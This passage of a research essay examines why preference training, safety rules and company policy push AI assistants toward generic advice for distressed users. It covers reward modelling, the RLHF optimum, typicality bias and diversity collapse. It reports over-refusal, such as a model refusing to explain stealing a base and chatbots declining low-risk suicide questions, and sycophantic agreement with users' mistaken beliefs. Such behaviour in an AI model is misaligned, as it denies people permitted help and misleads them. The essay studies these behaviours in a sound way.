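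DPL can also make reward models cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range of predicted scores. This helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to the safe one in 25.1% of pairs, while the best cautious version did so in 13.4%.

The same caution would make generic advice more likely. In the worked example, a tailored reply may be worth 0, while the list is always worth 0.2, so a reward model that scores replies by their worst outcomes will score the list higher. Scoring by the mean also favours the list, because under the DPL formula a reply that usually loses to another has the lower mean, and each tailored reply loses to the list two times in three.

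No method that learns only from comparisons can avoid this problem in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example in which one option is always worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Raters choose each option half the time. They would make the same choices if the second option were equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, but its average value would then be −1 instead of 1.

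DPL could be more useful as a warning. If the tailored replies all have wide ranges, the message probably lacks something important, and the assistant could ask about it. The paper doesn't test this use, but it recommends that developers examine cases with wide ranges by hand.

### Separate reward models for different groups

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn a set of reward models, ideally including one for each group of raters with the same preferences, without knowing who belongs to which group. The method starts with a random pool of candidate models and goes through the raters' recorded choices in random order. At each choice, it discards the candidates that disagree, unless all the remaining candidates do. When one candidate is left or the choices run out, it keeps a survivor and starts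 again with a new order. It then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

A developer could later use a few examples of a user's preferences to choose the reward model that best fits that user. If the groups matched the three causes of exhaustion, each reward model would rank the right tailored reply first.

But the groups consist of raters, whose differences may not match those between users in distress. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a group as annotators who would rank all the options in the same order. Among paid raters, such groups might reflect a taste for lists or for gentle language, and perhaps none of the raters has had sleep apnoea. DPL has the same weakness, because a wide range can mean only that raters disagree about bullet points.

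People's needs also change. *Echo-N1* (2025) assumes that the kind of empathy a person wants depends on recent events, health and mood. Someone who normally likes enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical guidance under stress. The paper doesn't establish how common such changes are, but the new parent clearly needs different advice from a year ago. A reward model that captured their usual preferences perfectly could still fail to account for the new baby.

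Methods for modelling individual preferences have had limited success. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions and what each user wanted in an answer. A language model wrote one reply that met the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Without information about the user, the best general model chose the right reply for 75.94% of questions about lifestyle and personal development, the subject closest to ordinary distress. Four reward-modelling methods designed for personal preferences scored between 49.3% and 67.3%.

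Three of these methods beat an ordinary reward model fine-tuned for the same test, which scored 57.5%, though one did so by less than one percentage point. The comparison may be unfair to these methods, because the data contained only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt methods that normally use several. General models could score 75.94% without understanding individual users that well, because the rejected replies were slightly less helpful overall and some of the personal criteria overlapped with what most people like.

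A more direct approach is to give the reward model the missing facts. *PERM* (2026), a paper on emotional support, argues that judging only the assistant's reply leads to generic expressions of empathy. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026), the reward model receives information about the user and writes criteria for that person before scoring a reply. For the exhausted user, someone would first have to find out about the baby, the snoring or the second job.

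## How optimisation turns a mild preference into a standard reply

A trained assistant could write a generic reply nearly every time, even if the reward model scores it only slightly above a tailored one. This is the third premise, and a short calculation shows when it happens in an idealised version of training.

### The best model under the penalty

For a single message x, which the formulas below leave out to stay short, the penalised objective of RLHF is

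Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where Σ means adding up over all possible replies y. Its known solution, which DPO also uses, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all replies. To check the solution, we can rearrange it, as in DPO, to r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels out and what remains is

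β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Dividing the formula for one reply, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the raters' odds of choosing a over b as e^(r(a) − r(b)). The trained model's odds of producing a rather than b are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

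### From 60% to 98%

Suppose raters compare a generic reply to the exhausted user with a tailored one and choose the generic reply 60% of the time. The odds of choosing the generic reply are therefore 1.5, and the reward gap between the two replies is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model writes the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the odds after training are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives the generic reply 98% of the time.

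The table shows how often it would do so for other values, again from an even start.

| Raters who choose the generic reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

A β of 0.1 is plausible. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their experiments for *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. But real training only approximates this optimum. Developers may stop early, and a reward model trained on limited data won't reproduce the raters' odds exactly.

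The same calculation applies to kinds of reply. If every generic reply scores ln 1.5 above every tailored one, and the reference model writes each kind half the time, 98% of replies will be generic after training. Training raises the probability of every generic reply by the same factor, so the wording of generic replies stays as varied as it was, and the model could still tell the exhausted user to rest in many different ways.

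*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this concentration to the goal of maximising expected reward, rather than to the penalty, which works against it. Xiao and colleagues point out that, without any penalty, the model with the highest expected reward gives the majority's choice every time, even when the preference is only 51% to 49%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every reply the reference model can write keeps some probability. In the 60-to-40 example, however, the tailored reply keeps only 1.7%, so a user who sends one message is very unlikely to see it. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when the penalty is weak, the model that training aims for is generally itself concentrated on a few outputs, so a developer can't fix the problem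 by optimising better.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model's replies should roughly match raters' preferences, so that a 60-to-40 split among raters produces a 60-to-40 split in replies. Standard RLHF does this only if β is 1 and the reference model writes all the replies equally often. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference model favours one reply so heavily that the trained model practically ignores a minority preference. In the 60-to-98 example, by contrast, the reference model wrote both replies equally often, and the small β alone caused the imbalance.

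If the reference model strongly favours generic advice, the trained model can keep giving it even when raters prefer tailored replies. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has produced a model that gives the exhausted user generic advice 99% of the time, and raters prefer the tailored reply 60 to 40. With β at 1, the trained model still gives generic advice 98.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 63% of the time. Someone who saw only the finished assistant might wrongly conclude that the raters preferred generic advice.

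To see how unevenly reference models divide probability between two replies, Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of replies with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model very often gave nearly all the probability to one reply in the pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If so, the result is only weak evidence about advice, because a short generic reply can be far more probable than one particular long tailored reply even if the model writes tailored replies half the time.

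One proposal is to replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output. In its practical form, this brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. But it would be a poor remedy for an exhausted user, because if a model gives newborn advice in a fixed share of its replies to the same message, most of the people who get that advice won't have a baby.

### What sycophancy shows about amplification

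The formula for π* applies to any feature of a reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to explain why preference training can make models agree more often with users' mistaken beliefs. Let g(y) be 1 if a reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, their first theorem is

share of replies with the feature after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

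The covariance is computed over the reference model's replies, and it is positive when replies with the feature tend to have larger weights e^(r/β). In the 60-to-40 example, the right-hand side is 0.48 for generic replies, so their share rises from 50% to 98%.

The theorem also shows that optimisation could make generic replies rarer. When β is large, the average score of each kind of reply determines whether generic replies become more or less common. When β is small, which means stronger optimisation, the few highest-scoring replies matter most. Suppose generic replies all score 0.4, while nine in ten tailored replies score 0 and the tenth scores 1. If the model starts out giving each kind half the time, after training it gives generic advice 56% of the time if β is 1, but only 2% of the time if β is 0.1. Strong optimisation therefore helps the user if the reward model gives high scores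 to excellent tailored replies. It might do so when the user has mentioned doing two jobs, but it has little information to base those scores on when the user's messages don't reveal the cause of the distress.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a fine-tuned model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one.

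This is good evidence that optimisation strengthens whatever leaning a reward model has, but not that reward models lean towards generic advice, because the experiment used questions with correct answers. On most prompts, the reward models also scored the correction higher.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several candidate replies can amplify even a tiny scoring advantage, because only the order of the scores matters. If each candidate is equally likely to be generic or tailored, and generic ones always score slightly higher, the best of four will be generic 94% of the time.

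Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest deduction from the reward that would stop a feature from becoming more common. In the 60-to-40 example, this is ln 1.5, the whole reward gap. To apply the deduction, a developer would need an automatic way to recognise generic advice. The deduction would also only keep such advice as common as it is in the reference model, which doesn't help much if that rate is already 99%.

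### A preference for the familiar

Raters may favour some replies simply because they sound familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this produces a typicality bias in preference data. They split the reward into two parts (leaving out a noise term that cancels):

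r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α is how strongly raters reward familiarity. The researchers use a pretrained model's log probability as the measure of familiarity, because such models give high probability to text that resembles what people commonly write. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

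The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When two replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power changes their relative odds. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so the power is 5. The reference model opens its reply to the exhausted user with "I'm sorry you're going through this" 60% of the time and with an equally good but less common sentence 40% of the time. Training raises the odds of the first opening from 1.5 to 1.5 to the power 5, or about 7.6, so the model uses it 88% of the time and the other sentence 12% of the time. The raters had no reason to prefer the first opening except that it was more familiar.

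To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then checked whether the more typical reply got the higher helpfulness score. α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with another pretrained model, GLM 4.5 Base, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

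These estimates can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, that is 100 times the average. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the formula gives a power of 6.7, but if raters respond to the average, the correct power at that length is only about 1.06. The example with a power of 5 therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its strength.

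The raters' odds are a safer guide. In the matched pairs, being one standard deviation more typical than the other reply multiplied a reply's odds of getting the higher helpfulness score by 1.42 to 1.47. Such a reply would win about 59 comparisons in 100, close to the invented 60-to-40 preference in the first calculation. With β at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either reply would end up writing the more typical one about 97% of the time.

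The estimate of α may still be too high. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and if familiar replies also tend to be clearer, part of α reflects real quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller pretrained models, this time without adjusting for correctness. The preferred reply was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Models rated the replies in one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, so a preference for typical text isn't limited to people.

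Stock advice is probably more typical than tailored advice. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how typical advice about distress is. "Try to get some rest" is easier to predict from the exhausted user's message than "Send your manager a list of both jobs." The difference should shrink once the user mentions the two jobs, since a reply about the manager is then less surprising.

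### Which stage of training removes variety

Typicality bias may explain why trained models repeat themselves, but stages other than preference training also narrow their output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They had 7B versions write 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They measured how much replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Instruct version answers directly and the Think version reasons first, but the researchers compared only final answers.

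| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in final reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

The changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety. DPO accounts for about a third of the loss in the Instruct version and very little of it in the Think version, whose fine-tuning had left less variety to remove. The examples used to fine-tune Think came from only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when the developers fine-tuned it on examples from more sources.

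Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's replies without any raters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stories varied in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Fine-tuning on more examples, or fitting them more closely, made the stories less varied. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the publicly released instruction-tuned versions, larger models generally wrote less varied ones.

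Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On the programming problems, some models were less varied than people and others were more varied. With enough examples, all four moved towards the human level of variety.

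The two results are consistent if fine-tuning mostly makes a model's output about as varied as its examples. That would explain why a model trained on thousands of survey respondents gives varied answers, while one trained on a narrow set of stories has a narrow range. This supports the earlier point that example replies alone could teach a model the stock reply.

Skobelev and colleagues weaken the claim that fine-tuning always reduces variety. They didn't test preference training, so their work doesn't weaken the calculation about raters. They accept that typicality bias and similar effects can persist however much preference data a developer collects. More data would only make the estimate of the raters' 60-to-40 preference more precise.

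### Whether trained models make worse raters

Models now do much of the rating, which could create a feedback loop. If preference training makes a model both write more predictably and rate predictable writing more highly, then using that model as a rater will make its successor even more predictable.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this loop in two open 7B families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Measured by an unrelated pretrained model, the trained models' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO did not extend it.

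Training hardly changed the models' preferences as judges. When judges chose the better story, the estimated increase in their preference for the more predictable one was always below one percentage point, though the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. A few points would matter in the 60-to-40 calculation, so the study doesn't rule out a loop, but it makes a strong one unlikely, at least for small models and short stories. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories.

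This finding is compatible with typicality bias, which concerns how much raters like familiar text. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead measured whether training a judge increases its preference for such text. A constant preference among raters is enough for the calculation to work.

### Varied wording, uniform advice

Replies can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3. On story prompts, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final Think version, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, 16 replies to one prompt contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct replies in the pretrained model and 1.8 after further training. An exhausted user who asks an assistant to try again may therefore get the same suggestions in different words.

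Part of this loss of variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues looked separately at correct answers and found that some of the lost variety had come from mistakes. In one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the loss was a narrowing among correct solutions. On story prompts, a judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Replies to distress probably follow the same pattern to some extent, because a pretrained model's varied output would include rude, confused and irrelevant replies.

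The researchers compared repeated replies to the same prompt, so low scores on these measures also don't prove that advice is generic. Tailoring means replies differ between users with different problems. If the overworked employee explains their situation 16 times and always gets the same good advice about their manager, variety is low but the advice is tailored. Variety across prompts is more relevant. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others in which RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts for summaries, but made no meaningful difference in general instruction-following tasks.

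Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", this produced five different jokes, whereas asking five separate times had produced the same joke each time. The method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Springer and colleagues also got more varied stories by asking for several at once, although the models' stories were still much less varied than those of their pretrained versions. For the exhausted user, an assistant could use such a list to consider a newborn, sleep apnoea and overwork as possible causes, but it would still have to ask which one applied.

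Most of this evidence comes from stories, summaries, mathematics and open questions, so applying it to distress is an inference. One reason to expect a similar effect is that many replies to a distressed person seem about equally good to a rater who doesn't know the cause, so a slight preference for the familiar can decide which one the rater chooses. But we can't work out from a measured loss of variety in stories how much less an assistant's advice depends on the user's circumstances. To find out, researchers could test the same model before and after preference training, using the exhausted user's message with each of the three causes added in turn, and count how many of its suggestions change with the cause.

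## Other causes: source text, safety rules and company choices

An assistant could give generic advice even without preference training. The advice might come from the model's training text, its developer's rules for sensitive subjects, or product decisions. Some of these causes affect the model through the raters who compare its replies, so they are only partly an alternative to the preference-training explanation.

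### Stock advice in the training text

Many self-help articles on the web describe tiredness and then recommend sleep, exercise and a visit to the doctor. A model pretrained on them will tend to give the same advice.

But the web also contains very different responses, such as the personal stories in most of the Reddit comments that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected. Pretraining therefore teaches a model the stock list along with several alternatives, and the prompt can determine which one it writes. A pretrained model would probably continue an advice column with tips and a forum thread with somebody's own story of burnout. Supervised fine-tuning makes the list a more permanent default, because the example replies establish what kind of text an assistant writes.

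*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes tests from late 2024 in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US one. This is a small clue that old text persists in replies. The number probably came from older web pages or older training examples, since nobody writing a new rule would choose it. We can't trace advice to rest and exercise this way, because it doesn't go out of date.

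*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, using preference data that contained no unsafe requests. When a user asked it how to kill themselves, it still expressed sympathy and recommended a mental health professional or a hotline. A model evidently doesn't need safety training to produce a standard referral. However, this is a single sample reply, and the referral could have come from pretraining, or from the model's supervised fine-tuning or preference training on ordinary conversations.

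### Emotional conversations before and after each stage

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) trained models on replies from Reddit peer-support forums. Every model came closer to the human replies, both with supervised fine-tuning alone and with fine-tuning followed by DPO. For Gemma, a Google model, emotional tone matched the human replies 13.5% better after fine-tuning alone and 9.0% better after fine-tuning and DPO, so adding DPO did not improve the match. The models were still only modestly good at choosing the same kind of support as the human replies, which mixed advice, validation and personal experience.

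*StageWell* (2026) is a collection of Chinese support conversations that includes preference data designed to correct particular faults. Early in a conversation, the preferred reply often fixes a lack of acknowledgement or a question that would reveal little. Later, it often fixes weak advice or a premature ending. After fine-tuning and then DPO, four models wrote replies more like the experts' than before, and the average of five measures of textual similarity rose from about 0.18 to 0.23. That gain comes from both training steps combined, and similar wording is only a rough sign of good support.

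These results suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the type of training. UltraChat's examples had no measurable effect on how well a model's questions and acknowledgements matched the supporters', but other examples can change how a model responds to distress. Preference training can also encourage better questions if the preference data favor responses that include them.

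Neither project shows what pretraining contributes, because companies had already trained at least some of the starting models to chat. Researchers could test this by showing a purely pretrained model a few sample exchanges, to establish the format, and then giving it the exhausted user's message. They could compare its replies with those of the same model after fine-tuning and after preference training. If the stock list were equally common at all three stages, the source text would be enough to explain it. If the list first became common after fine-tuning, the example replies used in fine-tuning would be the likely cause, and researchers could check whether they contain it. Only a further rise during preference training would be evidence that the raters' preferences contributed.

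### A reply specified by rules

A developer can also specify the form of a reply directly. Mu and colleagues wrote simple statements about replies, such as that a reply contains a short apology, and had a language model estimate the probability that each statement was true. If φᵢ(x, y) is one of these probabilities, or another feature calculated from them, and wᵢ is its weight, the total reward is

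r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

The first term is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, and the second is the rule-based reward. The researchers set the weights using artificial replies that followed or broke the rules in known ways.

They tested the method with a simplified example policy, which covered self-harm and three other subjects and did not reflect OpenAI's actual content policies. One category covers users who express a wish to harm themselves, such as someone who has been very sad and wants to end it all. The table compares some of the rules for this category with the stock reply to the exhausted user.

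| Feature of the reply | Example policy for self-harm | Stock reply to the exhausted user |
|---|---|---|
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | Required | Present |
| Encouragement to seek professional help | Required | Present, at the end |
| Gentle encouragement to seek help, for instance from someone trusted | Required | Present |
| Request for more information | Undesired | Absent |
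| Specific solutions other than seeking help | Better left out | Several |

A model that applied this policy to the exhausted user would give only sympathy and a referral, with no advice about sleep, breaks or exercise. Such a policy could therefore help explain why assistants mention a doctor and ask no questions, but not why they list half a dozen suggestions.

Mu and colleagues wanted rules partly because raters had made poor choices without precise instructions. In one experiment on responses to self-harm messages, some raters preferred replies that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The raters didn't know the user's country and these raters apparently assumed it was the US.

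A rule can also outweigh raters' preferences. Suppose raters choose a question over the stock reply 60% of the time, which gives the question a lead of 0.41 points. If a rule deducts 1 point from any reply that asks for information, the question falls 0.59 points behind. If the reference model writes the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will ask the question only about 0.3% of the time.

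### Whether caution spreads to ordinary fatigue

The exhausted user hasn't mentioned self-harm, so rules like these affect them only if the caution spreads. Mu and colleagues saw this happen with refusals. Their first set of human safety data had three examples in which refusing was right for every one in which it was wrong. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the resulting model refused all kinds of requests. Even after they corrected the imbalance, a model trained on the human data refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

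The rule-based reward was less prone to this problem because it directly penalised unnecessary refusals during training. People agreed with 96% of the automatic labels that put a message in the self-harm category, so few harmless messages would have come under its rules by mistake.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, examined behavior closer to the stock reply. The study tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three mental health professionals and trainees each played up to five fictional clients in July 2025. Every client's script had seven statements, each introducing one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or a stressful event. The participants put the statements into their own words, sent them to the model and coded its 829 replies.

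The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, without specifying what kind. But only 14% of its replies invited the client to say more, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% if the disclosure came in the seventh message, about a sixth of the chance if it came in the first. Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because clinical guidelines favour continued conversation and a person who has just confided in a chatbot may feel dismissed.

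However, the drop may be due to the length of the conversation rather than the risk. Each message added one risk factor, so longer conversations always contained more of them. The study had no harmless conversations for comparison, so the drop might be just as large for someone who sends seven messages about moving house. The study also did not test which part of the training caused the behavior, though other researchers could, because the model's developers have published its training data and code. The statements about stressful events come closest to ordinary distress, but they were mixed in with much more serious disclosures.

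Chatbots do seem to extend their caution to low-risk questions about suicide. In the tests that Petrova describes, 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions directly, and researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. Gemini directly answered only 25% of the very low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. ChatGPT often failed to answer low-risk questions directly, including a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Instead of answering, the chatbots often gave generic messages about talking to a friend or a professional, or calling a hotline. The researchers suggested that single words such as "firearm" might have triggered some refusals.

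The exhausted user's message contains no such word, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary fatigue. Researchers could test for a connection by adding "and I feel hopeless" to the message. If caution from crisis training is spreading to ordinary messages, the longer message should get more referrals and fewer questions, and replies to the original should gradually become more like replies to the longer one during safety training. If raters simply like stock advice, safety training shouldn't change replies to the original much.

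### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Companies also decide how they want assistants to behave, and some publish those decisions. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the *Model Spec* (2025), whose general principles include maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and minimising harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists rules that include "Support users in mental health discussions" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice." Neither rule calls for a list of tips, but the second could easily encourage referrals, because telling an exhausted person to see a doctor is helpful and doesn't amount to medical advice.

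OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone, depth and format are defaults that users can change. An exhausted user who only wants to talk can therefore tell the assistant not to give advice. But many users won't think of doing so, so they get the default.

OpenAI also says that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, so a specific policy can replace many separate judgements and reduce "variation across similar prompts". This makes the assistant more predictable, but it could also make replies more generic, since the new parent, the user with sleep apnoea and the overworked employee may send almost identical messages. OpenAI was describing policies in general, though, and did not say that it wanted uniform replies to distress.

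The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they may not always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the document, teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to cover unusual cases. A rule about mental health is therefore evidence of what the company intended, but researchers still have to test the assistant to see what it does.

### OpenAI's changes for sensitive conversations

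In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on tests of a system that could switch models for a single message about a "sensitive and emotional" topic. Such a system could also affect conversations about ordinary distress, depending on how broadly OpenAI defines an emotional topic. Users could check for a switch fairly easily, because Turley said that ChatGPT would tell them which model was active if they asked.

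OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). For this update, the company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guides became 65–80% less common. Clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what makes a good reply.

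The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI estimated that each of these affected between 0.07% and 0.15% of users in a given week. The update did not cover ordinary exhaustion. But OpenAI also revised the Model Spec so that models would pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and a message about weeks of exhaustion and failing work could look like such a sign. An assistant trained to notice these signs might add a referral in case the user is in danger.

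The published example replies include questions. In one example, a user prefers talking to AI than to people, and the reply encourages human friendships, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. In another, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply offers calming exercises, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor, and asks what feels most frightening. These replies don't follow the 2024 example policy, which discouraged requests for information. If replies like the second one influenced how ChatGPT responds to tiredness, it might offer stock exercises, but it might also ask a question.

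### Unwanted reassurance

By early 2026, users were complaining that ChatGPT treated them as if they were upset. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which introduced a new default model in March, OpenAI acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It said the new model would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The news site 9to5Mac said these formulaic replies had inspired memes.

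OpenAI illustrates the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins its reply by telling the user that they are not broken. The reassurance seems out of place for a fairly ordinary question, as we would expect if caution had spread from more serious conversations. But OpenAI doesn't explain where the habit came from, and raters who liked warm openings could also have produced it.

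The complaints changed the assistant's tone, and the new reply drops that opening, but its advice is still largely generic. It still begins with reassurance, and it gives nine numbered explanations, compared with six in the old reply. Most of them would suit almost any single person in San Francisco. It does mention that the user is about to move to New York, a fact that wasn't in the question. Both replies ask for details only at the end, after a long list.

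OpenAI's later changes for acute risk were narrower. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI did not design them as a general memory of the user, so they would not record that the exhausted user has a newborn. When the company compared everyday chats with and without the notes, it found the replies broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This suggests that the notes didn't make ordinary replies much worse, although users' preferences may not be a sensitive test for generic advice.

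### Rules that work through raters

Whether a written rule is a separate cause from preference training depends on how it reaches the model. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI connected the document with human feedback and planned to explore whether models could learn from it directly. If a developer gives the rule to raters, the rule affects the model through preference training, much as Anthropic's written principles did in its work on relationship advice.

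*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists many rules of this kind. Raters following one rule accept the reply that "fosters mental well-being", while those following another accept the reply that best solves the actual problem. The stock reply to the exhausted user would probably do well under the first rule because it is kind and recommends healthy habits. To apply the second, a rater would need to know what the problem is. The choice of rule could therefore decide whether the preference data favour generic advice, even with the same raters and replies.

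In that case the first premise would be partly wrong about the raters' motives. They would be choosing generic replies to follow their instructions, whatever their own preferences. Researchers could test this by having one group of raters follow the developer's rules and another choose the replies they prefer. If only the first group favours generic replies, the developer can fix the problem by rewriting the instructions.

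A rule-based reward bypasses the preference data but adds to the same total reward, so optimisation strengthens the behaviour it favours just as it strengthens the behaviour raters prefer. Retraining the model without the rule would show how much the rule contributed. Source text and example replies act earlier, by shaping the reference model. Routing acts after training, by changing which model answers, although that model has usually had preference training too.

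OpenAI's account of its October 2025 update doesn't explain how the clinicians' work affected training. OpenAI could have used their ideal replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and their ratings as preference data or only to test the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this account how much of the change in ChatGPT's replies came from preference training.

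## What an assistant must know to tailor its reply

Even if a developer removed every bias from an assistant's training, the assistant would still have only what the exhausted user had written. To tailor its reply, it needs information about what is causing the distress, what the user can do about it, and what kind of help they want.

To give good advice, an assistant must know the user's circumstances as well as the cause of their distress. Suppose two users are covering for a departed colleague. One has a reasonable manager and can safely send her a list of the duties of both jobs. The other is on probation at a company that recently dismissed someone for complaining about workload, so sending such a list could get them fired. Similarly, a new parent can't ask relatives to take a night feed if they all live abroad.

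People also want different kinds of help. Some want to be heard, others want to think aloud with someone who helps them work out their own view, and others want advice. The new parent may know exactly what is wrong and have tried every tip already, so a kind word might help more than another suggestion.

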